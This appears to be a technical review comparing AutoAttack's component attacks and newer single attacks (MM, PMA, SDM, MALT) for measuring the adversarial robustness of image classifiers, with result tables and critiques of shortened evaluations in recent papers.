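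The table gives the attack success rate, as a percentage of all test images, for the l-infinity runs without random starts or Expectation over Transformation. Robust accuracy is 100 minus this rate. The last column gives the average number of passes per image.

| Attacks run | WideResNet | PreActResNet | XCiT | Sparse ResNet | Passes (WideResNet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 28.6 | 38.8 | 40.3 | 64.3 | 196 |
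| + APGD-T | 32.2 | 41.4 | 41.8 | 75.6 | 1,440 |
| + FAB-T | 32.2 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 75.6 | 3,290 |
| + Square Attack | 32.2 | 41.4 | 41.9 | 86.5 | 6,683 |

On the WideResNet, APGD-T lowered robust accuracy from 71.4% to 67.8%. FAB-T and Square Attack then used another 5,243 passes per image, more than three quarters of the total, without fooling the model on any more images. Running time was roughly proportional to the number of passes. The full ensemble took 4.4 times as long as the two APGD attacks and 33 times as long as APGD-CE alone.

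The other settings gave almost the same result. In 24 runs of the full ensemble on the three adversarially trained networks, across both norms, FAB-T broke one extra picture in five runs and Square Attack did so in one. APGD-T helped in every run, by 1.1 to 3.9 points. Random starts and Expectation over Transformation changed the final figure by two pictures at most. The test of Expectation over Transformation was weak, though. Switching it on only raised APGD-CE's passes on the WideResNet from 196 to 197, so it can't have averaged many gradients, and on a network without randomness there is nothing to average out anyway.

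On the sparse ResNet, by contrast, APGD-T added 11.3 points to the success rate, FAB-T added none, and Square Attack added another 10.9. Using only the two APGD attacks would have given a robust accuracy of 24.4%, compared with 13.5% for the full ensemble. Square Attack added between 9.6 and 10.7 points in the other three settings.

Melis and colleagues therefore recommend running only the two APGD attacks on standard robust models, and keeping the full ensemble for when evaluators suspect gradient obfuscation. They note that they tested few networks and only part of one dataset. On the WideResNet, FAB-T and Square Attack broke none of the 678 images that had survived both APGD attacks. With a sample of that size, the true rate could still be up to about 0.4% of survivors at 95% confidence, or 0.3 points of robust accuracy. A difference that small would rarely matter, but it could change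 the order of models with nearly equal scores on a leaderboard.

A bigger limitation is that the attacks run in a fixed order, so each attack's contribution depends on which ones ran before it. For example, Square Attack's 10.9 points on the sparse ResNet count only the pictures that all three gradient attacks missed. It might also have broken many of the pictures that those attacks had already broken.

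In the ablation, APGD-T always ran after APGD-CE, and only on the images APGD-CE had failed to break. It broke 36 of those images on the WideResNet, but it could in principle have failed on many of the images APGD-CE had already broken. The recommendation is also to use two attacks, which leaves open whether APGD-CE could also be dropped.

### Each attack alone

Croce and Hein's main table has 46 rows, one for each combination of network, dataset and norm. In 30 of them, APGD-T alone gave a robust accuracy within 0.3 points of AutoAttack's. Its estimate was between 0.3 and 1 point too high in five rows and more than a point too high in 11. Six of those 11 are MNIST networks. The other five are CIFAR-10 defences on which APGD-CE overstated robustness by more than 20 points, which suggests masked gradients.

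To isolate conventional robust networks, this comparison excludes the CIFAR-10 networks that AutoAttack reduced below 10% accuracy and those on which APGD-CE overestimated robust accuracy by more than five points. This leaves 16 of the 28 l-infinity networks on CIFAR-10. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained two of the 16 with a penalty on the curvature of the loss instead of adversarial training. The next table gives the range of each attack's gap to AutoAttack, in percentage points, for each group of networks. It omits one MNIST network that AutoAttack reduced to zero accuracy.

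| Dataset and norm | Networks | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity | 16 | 0.7 to 4.1 | 0 to 0.24 | 0.4 to 2.0 | 6.4 to 10.5 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity | 2 | 1.6 to 4.6 | 0.03 to 0.06 | 0.3 | 4.6 to 5.8 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity | 1 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 19.2 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 5 | 0.1 to 1.8 | 0 | 0.2 to 0.3 | 10 to 12 |
| ImageNet, l2 | 1 | 3.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 18.3 |
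| MNIST, l-infinity | 8 | 0.8 to 8.3 | 0.8 to 5.6 | 1.8 to 6.8 | 0 to 0.2 |

Outside MNIST, APGD-T is close enough to replace AutoAttack on every network in the table. On the 16 CIFAR-10 networks, its median gap is 0.02 points, or two images in 10,000. Robust accuracy under APGD-T alone is at most 0.24 points above that under the full ensemble, so adding APGD-CE, FAB-T and Square Attack lowers it by at most 0.24 points, which answers most of what the ablation left open.

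The selection rule excludes APGD-CE's worst failures, which makes that attack look stronger than it is. The rule probably favors APGD-T less. Two of the excluded networks are adversarially trained models on which the cross-entropy loss works badly. APGD-CE overstated robustness by 13.6 points on Pang and colleagues' model and by 8.7 points on Ding and colleagues' model, while APGD-T overstated it by 0.02 and 0.30 points, respectively.

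APGD-T also ranks the 16 networks in the same order as AutoAttack, and so does FAB-T, although its estimates are less accurate for every network. APGD-CE swaps three neighbouring pairs. In the largest of these swaps, it puts a network by Wong and colleagues 1.15 points above one by Mądry and colleagues, while AutoAttack puts it 0.83 points below. Square Attack swaps the same three pairs, although its figures are about nine points too high on average. No attack changes a verdict in this group, since all 16 networks stay far above 10%. Even a poor estimate of robust accuracy can therefore be good enough for a rough ranking of ordinary networks, as long as the error is similar for all of them.

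### Why APGD-T does better than APGD-CE

APGD-T uses a different loss from APGD-CE and adds nine targets. On conventional networks, nearly all of the improvement seems to come from the targets. Croce and Hein also ran untargeted APGD with the difference-of-logits ratio from five starting points, and its average gap on the 16 CIFAR-10 networks is 2.5 points. APGD-CE also averages 2.5 points with a single start, while APGD-T averages 0.06.

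Computing effort explains little of this. The untargeted attack's five restarts of 100 steps take 500 steps per picture, and APGD-T's nine targets take 900. On a network by Alayrac and colleagues, the untargeted attack's estimate of robust accuracy was 6.0 points too high, worse than APGD-CE's 4.1, and APGD-T reduced the gap to 0.24. This is plausibly because an untargeted attack tends to follow whichever wrong class seems easiest to reach at the start, which isn't always the easiest, while APGD-T tries each wrong class in turn.

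The name "APGD-DLR" in a paper is therefore ambiguous, because it can refer to either the targeted or the untargeted attack. The targeted attack can stand in for AutoAttack on most adversarially trained networks. The untargeted one is no better than APGD-CE on those networks, though it is much more reliable on networks whose logits make cross-entropy fail.

*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) proposes a version of PGD that stops when the search starts to cycle. Its comparison on CIFAR networks used APGD with cross-entropy only, because the two losses had given only marginally different results. Croce and Hein's figures would predict that similarity for the untargeted loss, but it doesn't justify leaving out the targeted attack, which would probably have lowered the APGD figures by two or three points.

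On ImageNet, APGD-T tries only nine of the 999 wrong classes but comes within 0.1 points of AutoAttack. This is limited evidence that nine classes are enough, because FAB-T uses the same nine, and both attacks could miss an adversarial example that leads to another class. APGD-CE and Square Attack aren't restricted to those classes, but both are much weaker on these networks. The ImageNet evidence also comes from only two networks, both by Engstrom and colleagues, and 1,000 images.

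### MNIST and Square Attack

The order of the attacks reverses on MNIST. Square Attack alone gives a robust accuracy within about 0.15 points of AutoAttack's on all eight networks in the table, and within 0.02 points on four. APGD-T overestimates it by 0.8 to 5.6 points. Because robust accuracy on MNIST is usually around 90%, these gaps are a large share of the failures. On a network by Jang and colleagues, 12.0% of images fail under AutoAttack, compared with 6.4% under APGD-T.

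Using APGD-T alone can also change how models rank. Jang and colleagues' network has a robust accuracy of 93.56% against APGD-T, about three points above Mądry and colleagues' 90.57%. Under AutoAttack, Mądry and colleagues' network is slightly ahead, with 88.50% compared with 87.99%.

Targets don't help on MNIST either. On six of the eight networks in the table, the untargeted attack with five restarts did better than APGD-T. Restarts had also made a clear difference to PGD on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network. The size of the permitted change may be part of the reason, though this is a guess that can't be tested from the table. On MNIST each pixel may move by 0.3 of the brightness range, about ten times as far as on CIFAR-10. Over that distance, the gradient near the original picture may be a poor guide to the loss at the edge of the permitted set, and Square Attack searches only at the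 edge.

AutoAttack's own figure is also less reliable on MNIST than elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, APGD-T and FAB-T usually come within a point of each other, so two different searches support the result. On MNIST, the result depends almost entirely on one run of Square Attack, which is a random search. A certificate for Zhang and colleagues' network shows that AutoAttack's figure there is at most 0.64 points too high, but an attack that matches AutoAttack on another MNIST network may only have matched what Square Attack happened to find.

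On other datasets, Square Attack alone would badly overstate robustness. It gives a higher robust accuracy than AutoAttack by about 5 points on CIFAR-100, 6 to 12 on CIFAR-10 and 18 to 19 on ImageNet. The ImageNet gaps are probably the largest because its images have about fifty times as many pixel values as those in CIFAR-10, while Square Attack is still limited to 5,000 queries. For the l-infinity ImageNet network, Square Attack gives 46.8%, about 1.7 times AutoAttack's 27.6%.

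Square Attack can fail even on networks with almost no robustness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) ran all four attacks separately on networks with privacy defences, which try to stop an attacker from reconstructing training pictures. The networks had no conventional adversarial training. On 1,024 pictures from FaceScrub, a collection of face photographs, AutoAttack reduced a ResNet-152's accuracy to zero with or without the defences. Square Attack alone reduced accuracy to between 0.2% and 3.8% on the undefended network and three of the defended ones, but left it at 88.8% on the network with a defence called MID. APGD-CE and APGD-T each reduced accuracy on that network to 0.9%, so either one alone would have shown that it had almost no robustness.

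The reason to keep Square Attack is therefore that it can still work on a network where gradient-based attacks fail. Except on MNIST, it doesn't give a good robustness figure by itself, and it takes up half of AutoAttack's passes in the worst case.

### Norms and architectures

Gradient attacks agree with AutoAttack more closely under l2 than under l-infinity. Croce and Hein's figures for APGD-T and AutoAttack match to two decimal places on all five CIFAR-10 networks they tested for l2 robustness, and APGD-CE comes within half a point on three of them. The ablation supports this less strongly. Adding APGD-T to APGD-CE gained 3.6 points under l-infinity and 1.1 under l2 on the WideResNet, and 1.5 and 1.2 on XCiT. The l2 norm alone doesn't make APGD-CE sufficient, since it would still have missed the half-point tolerance on all three adversarially trained networks and was 3.2 points too high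 on the l2 ImageNet network.

For l1, neither evaluation has any results, and the attacks are different. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) showed that earlier l1 attacks had ignored part of the threat model. An attack has to keep pixel values between 0 and 1 as well as respect the limit on the total change. If that limit is 12, a step that uses all of it on one pixel value wastes at least 11, because no value can move by more than 1. Croce and Hein worked out the exact projection onto the set that satisfies both constraints and built AutoAttack's l1 version of APGD on it. With this attack, they found that earlier work had overestimated l1 robustness. Since the projection alone could make an attack misleading, agreement between a single attack and AutoAttack under l-infinity or l2 is a poor reason to trust a single attack under l1.

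Architecture seems to matter less than training. Croce and Hein tested seven CIFAR-10 networks with the same WideResNet-28-10 architecture. On three of them, two trained adversarially and one trained with a curvature penalty, APGD-T overestimated robust accuracy by at most 0.02 points. On the other four, which used modified forms of adversarial training, it overestimated by 0.65 to 4.26 points. The 16 conventional networks range from a ResNet-18 to a 106-layer WideResNet, yet the overestimate was below 0.25 points for all of them. It was zero for a small convolutional network tested at a perturbation limit of 4/255, half the usual limit.

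There is less evidence on transformers, because the only one in either evaluation is the XCiT network in the ablation. On that network, the two APGD attacks together missed at most two of the 1,000 pictures that the full ensemble broke. Its results don't look unusual, and adding APGD-T helped less than it did on the two convolutional networks under l-infinity. But one transformer is weak evidence about others, and there is no figure for APGD-T alone.

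### Papers that run only part of AutoAttack

Recent papers differ in how much of AutoAttack they run and how well they explain it. Some run the full ensemble and add detail. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) also reports APGD-CE separately to show more closely how its models respond to gradient attacks. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) runs all four attacks and cites Square Attack as the reason to trust the result, since an attack that needs no gradients should expose a defence that only obfuscates them. It also tests four perturbation limits, from 1/255 to 8/255, while most papers test one.

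In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose A3, a small module that rescales a network's internal signals, and report results for each of AutoAttack's four attacks on a ResNet-18. Square Attack was the weakest of the four with and without the module, which they take as evidence that A3 doesn't obfuscate gradients. This is some evidence, but a network can pass this test and still have misleading gradients. For example, Square Attack was also the weakest of the four on Kim and Wang's defence in the 2020 table, where APGD-CE overestimated robust accuracy by 22 points.

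Their main results are more useful here because they show how a weaker attack can exaggerate an improvement. The table gives the robust accuracy of the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ordinary adversarial training, with A3, and with CAS, an earlier module of the same kind. "Own ensemble" is the worst case over four simpler attacks, including 20-step and 100-step PGD.

| Network | 100-step PGD | Own ensemble | AutoAttack |
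|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 47.51 | 46.05 | 44.28 |
| with A3 | 57.01 | 51.04 | 47.28 |
| with CAS | 48.93 | 46.97 | 43.40 |

A3 improves robust accuracy by 9.5 points under 100-step PGD but by only 3.0 points under AutoAttack, about a third as much. CAS appears to improve robust accuracy under PGD and the home-made ensemble, but AutoAttack shows a loss of 0.9 points. All three networks are adversarially trained, and each keeps more than 43% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. A single attack that ranks unrelated networks almost correctly can still give the wrong result when a paper on a new defence tests a modification to one of them, because the modification may change how well the attack works.

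*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) gives the most explicit justification for a shortened test. Wang replaces the last layer of existing robust networks with one that classifies an image by its distance to a typical example of each class. Wang drops FAB from the evaluation because it was much less effective than the other attacks and posed no threat to the networks tested. To save computation, Wang also cuts the APGD attacks from 100 steps to 40 and uses only a quarter of the CIFAR test images. Wang acknowledges the resulting figures are about 0.5 points above those on RobustBench, but argues that comparisons remain fair because all the networks were tested the same way.

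Dropping FAB is reasonable for the original networks because FAB adds little on conventional models, but it is harder to justify for the modified ones. Wang states that the new layer obfuscates gradients, and FAB-T did better than APGD-T on five CIFAR-10 defences in Croce and Hein's table. On all five, APGD-CE had overestimated robust accuracy by at least seven points. Wang compensates by attacking two smoother substitutes for each modified network and by keeping Square Attack.

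The fairness argument also has a gap, because it assumes that 40-step attacks overstate the robustness of the original and modified networks by the same amount. If the modified network is harder to attack, they may overstate its robustness by more. The reported gains on CIFAR range from 0.4 to 5.6 points, and the smallest is no bigger than the error that Wang concedes. In one supporting result, a plain distance-based layer improved a CIFAR-100 network by 4.6 points, measured with APGD-CE alone. APGD-CE can be wrong by that much on an ordinary CIFAR-100 network with an unmodified last layer.

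*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) shortens the attacks further, to ten steps with five restarts for APGD and FAB and 2,000 tries for Square Attack. Its description of the metric gives no reason for these cuts. The paper uses AutoAttack instead of PGD alone to rule out gradient masking as the source of its results, but it runs Square Attack only on image tasks. It attacks its language models by altering the numerical representation of the input words, using only attacks that need gradients. Square patches make no sense on text, so the omission is understandable, but it removes the only attack in the set that could have ruled out gradient masking for those models.

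## Single attacks built to match AutoAttack

APGD-T matches AutoAttack on most adversarially trained networks, but it takes 900 steps per image. Several groups have since designed single attacks to match AutoAttack's result in less time. They have changed four parts of the search: the loss the attack maximizes, the wrong class it targets, its starting point, and the direction it moves in.

### Losses that compare two classes

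Cross-entropy has a weakness besides vanishing gradients. It depends only on the probability of the correct class, whereas an attack succeeds when some wrong class has a higher probability than the correct one. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, illustrate the difference with two altered versions of one image, both within the limit of 8/255:

| Version | Correct class | Strongest wrong class | Cross-entropy | Network's answer |
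|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30.25% | 20.24% | 1.196 | right |
| B | 34.74% | 57.45% | 1.057 | wrong |

An attack that maximizes cross-entropy would favour version A, which has the higher loss but doesn't fool the network because it spreads the remaining probability over nine wrong classes. Version B puts most of it on one. On three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, PGD with cross-entropy failed on 173 to 215 images that another attack broke, depending on the network and the other attack.

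Carlini and Wagner's logit margin, z_max − z_y, avoids this problem, where z_y is the correct class's logit and z_max is the highest wrong logit. If the permitted set contains any adversarial example, the point with the highest margin is adversarial. The attack may still fail to find that point, partly because the margin depends on only one wrong class at a time, and that class can change during the search.

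The attack in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) fixes a wrong class t in advance and maximizes z_t − z_y, the logit of t minus the logit of the true class y. It then repeats this with other target classes. In 20-step tests on CIFAR-10, replacing cross-entropy with the untargeted margin raised the success rate by 0.9 percentage points, and fixing the targets raised it by another 2.2. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, the gains were 3.2 and 2.5 points.

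The Minimum-Margin attack saves time by ranking the wrong classes by their probability on the original image, attacking them in that order and stopping at the first success. Its versions include MM3, with three targets and 20 steps per target, and MM+, with nine targets and 100 steps. Both use APGD's rule for halving the step size. The table compares them with AutoAttack's targeted version, the current standard, on networks that Gao and colleagues trained adversarially. The last two columns give running time as a share of AutoAttack's.

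| Network and dataset | AutoAttack | MM3 | MM+ | MM3 time | MM+ time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 46.12 | 46.69 | 46.11 | 2% | 24% |
| WideResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 49.82 | 50.26 | 49.82 | 2% | 27% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 22.53 | 22.98 | 22.53 | 3% | 25% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 47.36 | 49.15 | 47.29 | 1% | 18% |

The paper's headline claim of performance comparable to AutoAttack's in 3% of the time is about MM3, and it compares MM3 with AutoAttack's older untargeted version. Compared with the current version, MM3 gives a robust accuracy about half a point too high on three networks and 1.8 points too high on SVHN. MM+ matches AutoAttack on all four, but it is slower than MM3, taking about a quarter of AutoAttack's time. MM+ is close to APGD-T with a different loss, so its agreement with AutoAttack is not very surprising.

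### The probability margin

The Probability Margin Attack (PMA) by Xie and colleagues doesn't fix a target. Its main loss replaces the two logits with probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{pm} = p_{max} - p_y = \frac{e^{z_{max}} - e^{z_y}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

The gradient of this loss has two parts:

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{pm} = p_y\,\nabla_x(-\log p_y) + p_{max}\,\nabla_x(\log p_{max})$$

The gradient of the probability margin has two parts. The first is the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy, which lowers the probability of the correct class, and the second raises the probability of the strongest wrong class. The probability margin weights these parts by p_y and p_max, whereas the logit margin weights them equally, since −log p_y + log p_max equals z_max − z_y. For a network with logits 5, 3, 1 and 0, where the first class is correct, the weights are 0.86 and 0.12. The attack therefore begins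 much like one on cross-entropy, which pushes towards every wrong class in proportion to its probability. As p_max catches up with p_y, the weights even out and the direction becomes that of the logit margin.

PMA reaches this loss in two stages. With K₁ as the step at which the second stage begins, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} p_{max} & \text{before } K_1 \text{, on even-numbered starts} \\ -p_y & \text{before } K_1 \text{, on odd-numbered starts} \\ p_{max} - p_y & \text{from } K_1 \text{ onwards} \end{cases}$$

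Because the published algorithm numbers its starts from one, the single-start run in the main comparison spent its first 25 steps only lowering p_y. The step size starts each stage at 2ε, which is 16 brightness levels when ε is 8, and falls towards zero along a cosine curve.

Gao and colleagues' results seem to contradict the choice of loss. They compared the plain logit margin with six rescaled versions in a 20-step targeted attack on CIFAR-10. The plain margin broke 5,219 of 10,000 images, the probability margin 5,172 and targeted DLR 5,078. Xie and colleagues found the probability margin stronger than the logit margin on all 29 networks they tested with PGD. The most likely explanation is that their PGD attack was untargeted. A loss that takes several wrong classes into account should help when the attack has to find its own target, but help much less when the target is fixed. Consistent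 with this, Xie and colleagues also ran targeted APGD alongside PMA on ten CIFAR-10 networks, and the combined figures with DLR, the logit margin and the probability margin differed by at most 0.06 points.

### Agreement on 29 leaderboard networks

Xie and colleagues took the 29 networks from the top of RobustBench's l-infinity leaderboards. The table gives PMA's gap to AutoAttack, in percentage points.

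| Dataset | Architecture | Networks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNets and variants | 9 | −0.03 to 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | mixed classifier | 1 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNets | 6 | 0.06 to 0.31 |
| CIFAR-100 | XCiT transformers | 2 | 0.13 to 0.23 |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt (convolutional) | 6 | 0.08 to 0.11 |
| ImageNet | Swin and ViT transformers | 3 | 0.09 to 0.16 |
| ImageNet | WideResNet variant | 1 | 0.10 |
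| ImageNet | mixed classifier | 1 | 0.34 |

The average gap between PMA and AutoAttack is 0.08 points on CIFAR-10, 0.16 on CIFAR-100 and 0.12 on ImageNet, and PMA is within the half-point tolerance on every network. It also ranks the networks in the same order as AutoAttack within each dataset. APGD-CE overstated robustness on the same networks by 1.7 to 8.9 points. Transformers seem no harder for PMA to attack than convolutional networks. Xie and colleagues say that PMA beat AutoAttack on three CIFAR-10 networks, but their table shows that it won on two, by three images each, and tied on the third.

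The two-stage schedule seems to matter more than the new loss. With the same loss, plain PGD left robust accuracy 0.5 to 1.1 points higher than PMA on every network. An earlier attack, Margin Decomposition, has the same two stages but uses the logit margin. It came within 0.2 points of PMA on 23 of the 29 networks, and the largest difference was 0.55 points. A version of PGD that alternates between losses also stayed within half a point of AutoAttack on all but the two mixed classifiers. So on ordinary robust networks, several 100-step attacks with different losses agree with AutoAttack.

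The choice of attack matters more for the mixed classifiers, which combine the outputs of an accurate network and a robust one. The alternating PGD attack overestimated robust accuracy by 0.9 points on the CIFAR-10 mixture and 1.0 on the ImageNet mixture. AutoAttack's figure for the CIFAR-10 mixture is also doubtful, because PMA and 16 other attacks together lowered it from 68.06% to 67.07%. They lowered the figures for the other nine CIFAR-10 networks by only 0.07 to 0.18 points.

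Xie and colleagues call PMA the strongest individual attack, but they did not compare it with APGD-T alone. Croce and Hein's results suggest that APGD-T would have come slightly closer to AutoAttack than PMA did, though with nine times as many steps.

SDM, which Liu and colleagues published in May 2026, divides the search further. It first lowers the probability of the correct class. Each later stage widens the probability margin while pushing down one of the other high-scoring classes. A run of 100 steps has two cycles of five stages, with ten steps in each stage. On eight adversarially trained ResNet-34 networks for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, SDM's gap to AutoAttack ranged from −0.22 to 0.67 points and averaged 0.25, and SDM used 15% to 20% of AutoAttack's compute. On a Swin-L transformer for ImageNet, the gap was 0.21 points, and SDM took 3.1 hours while AutoAttack took 112.

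These results are promising but less convincing than PMA's. Liu and colleagues chose the stage lengths using some of the same networks, and they concede that other architectures or datasets may need new settings. In their CIFAR-10 results, APGD is stronger than SDM at l-infinity limits of 16/255 and above, although they describe SDM as the strongest of four attacks at every perturbation limit.

### A test on a million images

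An attack that needs little compute makes much larger tests possible. Xie and colleagues built a set of one million images from Conceptual Captions, a collection of captioned pictures from the web, after removing icons, unusual pictures and placeholders for missing images. Because the images have no ImageNet labels, the team measured relative robustness, the share of images on which the attack fails to change the network's original answer, whether or not that answer was right.

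Xie and colleagues ran PMA on five leading ImageNet networks. Relative robustness was above 59% on the ImageNet test images and below 19% on the million web images, and the networks' ranking changed. They present this as a gap between small-scale and large-scale evaluation.

The number of images can't explain a fall of 40 points, though. With a random sample of 5,000 images, the standard error of a percentage is at most 0.7 points. On 10,000 images drawn at random from the million, PMA gave relative robustness of 16.5% to 18.0%, much like the result on the full set. The content of the images is a more likely cause. Many web pictures probably show none of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the network's first answer is a weak guess that a small change can overturn. The test is therefore better evidence about unfamiliar images than about small test sets. Xie and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch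 between the images and the classes, and added a test with CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. PMA again did best among the attacks, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the number of images from that of their content.

On the 10,000-image sample, PMA's gap to AutoAttack was 0.10 to 0.42 points on four of the networks and 0.76 on the mixed classifier. On one network, PMA took 12 minutes and AutoAttack more than six hours. At those rates, a million images would take PMA about 20 hours and AutoAttack 26 days.

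### Choosing the target class

AutoAttack's targeted attacks try only the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image, which leaves 990 untried on ImageNet. MALT, by Melamed and colleagues, keeps targeted APGD with the DLR loss but chooses the nine classes differently.

MALT ranks classes by the same distance estimate as FAB-T, here with the l2 norm. The estimate is the logit difference divided by the norm of the gradient difference. The logit difference is the gap that must close for a class to overtake the correct one, and the norm measures how quickly that gap can close as the image changes.

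Suppose class A is 2 logits behind the correct class and the gradient difference has norm 1, while class B is 3 logits behind with norm 3. AutoAttack would rank A first because its logit is higher. But the boundary with A is at distance 2 and the boundary with B is at distance 1, so an attacker limited to perturbations of size 1.5 can reach B but not A.

MALT computes this ratio for the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits and attacks the nine with the smallest ratios. Unlike FAB-T, it computes the ratio only once, on the original image, which works only if the gradients stay roughly the same across the permitted set. Melamed and colleagues prove a version of this for two-layer networks, under simplifying assumptions and only for directions at right angles to the data. On real networks, they found that the gradient changed little along random directions and more along adversarial ones.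 The distance formula also assumes an l2 limit, while their main tests used l-infinity.

MALT was tested on nine RobustBench networks, using 10,000 images for CIFAR-100 and 5,000 for ImageNet. The two WideResNets of each size were trained with different methods.

| Dataset and network | AutoAttack | MALT | Extra images broken | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 (a) | 38.83 | 38.79 | 4 | 3.4 |
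| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 (b) | 39.18 | 39.18 | 0 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 (a) | 42.67 | 42.66 | 1 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 (b) | 36.88 | 36.81 | 7 | 3.4 |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 59.90 | 59.84 | 3 | 5.2 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 58.88 | 58.82 | 3 | 5.2 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L+ | 57.96 | 57.94 | 1 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet, Swin-B | 56.56 | 56.54 | 1 | 5.0 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B+ | 56.52 | 56.48 | 2 | 5.0 |

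Across all nine networks, MALT broke 22 images that AutoAttack missed, out of 65,000 attempts. Melamed and colleagues report that it also broke every image that AutoAttack broke. APGD's randomness can shift the CIFAR-100 results slightly, so there they counted only images for which MALT's target was outside the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. The difference in robust accuracy is far too small to matter for most purposes, but the 22 images show that AutoAttack's shortlist of target classes sometimes omits the one that would work. For two ImageNet images, the successful targets ranked 18th and 52nd by logit. Considering all the wrong classes instead of 100 did not change the result on Swin-L.

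Nearly all of MALT's speed-up over AutoAttack comes from leaving out FAB-T and Square Attack, not from better targeting. MALT takes 1,900 passes per surviving image, while AutoAttack takes 9,727. MALT takes 100 more passes than APGD-T because it has to compute extra gradients. The speed-up is smaller on CIFAR-100 because more images fail early there, so fewer go through all four of AutoAttack's attacks.

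The tables compare MALT with the full ensemble, not with APGD-T alone, so they don't show how much the new targets contribute. On Croce and Hein's CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks, APGD-T was already within 0.1 points of AutoAttack. The new targets may therefore contribute about 0.1 points or less on ordinary robust networks. On CIFAR-10, they can only change the order in which the attack tries the same nine classes.

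### Starting points and search directions

Attacks usually start from random pixel noise, which barely changes the network's output, so several starts may lead to the same wrong class. Tashiro, Song and Ermon proposed output-diversified initialisation in 2020. It gives each logit a random weight and takes a few steps to increase the weighted sum before the main attack begins. Using different weights for each start moves the starts towards different classes.

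Xie and colleagues tested a later attack in this line, Adaptive AutoAttack, which adapts the starting direction instead of drawing it at random. They also tested the conjugate-gradient attack, which changes the search direction. Each of its steps combines the current gradient with the previous direction, in a proportion that depends on how the gradient has changed. APGD's momentum, by contrast, always has the same weight. With 100 steps each on five CIFAR-10 WideResNets, the gaps to AutoAttack were as follows:

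| Attack | Gap to AutoAttack |
|---|---|
| Adaptive AutoAttack | 0.48 to 1.59 |
| Conjugate-gradient attack | 0.88 to 1.19 |
| PMA | −0.03 to 0.21 |

The original comparison includes two more networks, but their figures for the two rival attacks are identical to the second decimal, which looks like a copying error. The 100-step limit may also have put the rival attacks at a disadvantage, because diverse starting points help most when an attack has many restarts, and a short test allows few.

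PMA does better with one long run than with several short ones. When Xie and colleagues divided its 100 steps among more starts, robust accuracy on one CIFAR-10 network rose from 67.72% with one start to 67.80% with two and 68.18% with five. The same pattern held on the other five networks they tried. PMA's first stage already gives the second a useful starting point, which may be why random restarts add so little.

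They also replaced PMA's update, which uses the sign of the gradient, with Adam, a common optimizer for training networks. PMA was much weaker with Adam, leaving robust accuracy 2.3 to 6.5 points higher on six networks. Their implementation of Adam also handled the perturbation limit differently, so the update rule may not account for the whole difference.

### Who tested these attacks, and on which networks

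Most of these figures come from the attacks' own designers, and the rest come from the designers of a rival attack. Xie and colleagues don't compare PMA with MALT, Melamed and colleagues don't compare MALT with PMA, and Liu and colleagues leave out both. *RobustBench* lists a MALT result for its top CIFAR-100 entry, but the figure is identical to the one MALT's designers published, so it probably isn't a separate test. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) cites LAFEAT, an attack that also uses a network's intermediate layers, as proof that a single attack can do better than an ensemble, but doesn't retest it. In 2026, Wang needed an evaluation that took less computation and used a shortened AutoAttack rather than one of the new attacks.

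The PMA and MALT papers report AutoAttack figures that agree to within 0.04 points on four CIFAR-100 networks, so their other results on those networks should be roughly comparable. Robust accuracy under MALT is 0.13 to 0.39 points lower than under PMA on all four, but MALT uses about nine times as many passes on an image that survives the attack.

On ImageNet, AutoAttack gives 57.26% for a published Swin-L network in Xie and colleagues' results and 59.90% for the same network in Melamed and colleagues'. Different test images or image processing could explain this. The 2.6-point difference is much larger than any gap between PMA or MALT and AutoAttack, so it would be a mistake to compare a single attack's result from one paper with AutoAttack's from the other.

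A bigger weakness is that nearly all the networks are adversarially trained, and adversarial training usually relies on cross-entropy or a close relative. A different loss in the evaluation may therefore have an advantage. Gao and colleagues provide a useful test of this. They trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, one on images from a cross-entropy attack and the other on images from a logit-margin attack, and then evaluated both with several attacks:

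| Evaluation | Trained on cross-entropy | Trained on the margin |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, cross-entropy | 51.14 | 51.47 |
| PGD, untargeted margin | 49.95 | 53.26 |
| APGD-CE | 48.58 | 48.16 |
| APGD, untargeted DLR | 48.85 | 52.76 |
| MM+ | 46.12 | 45.22 |
| AutoAttack | 46.12 | 45.26 |

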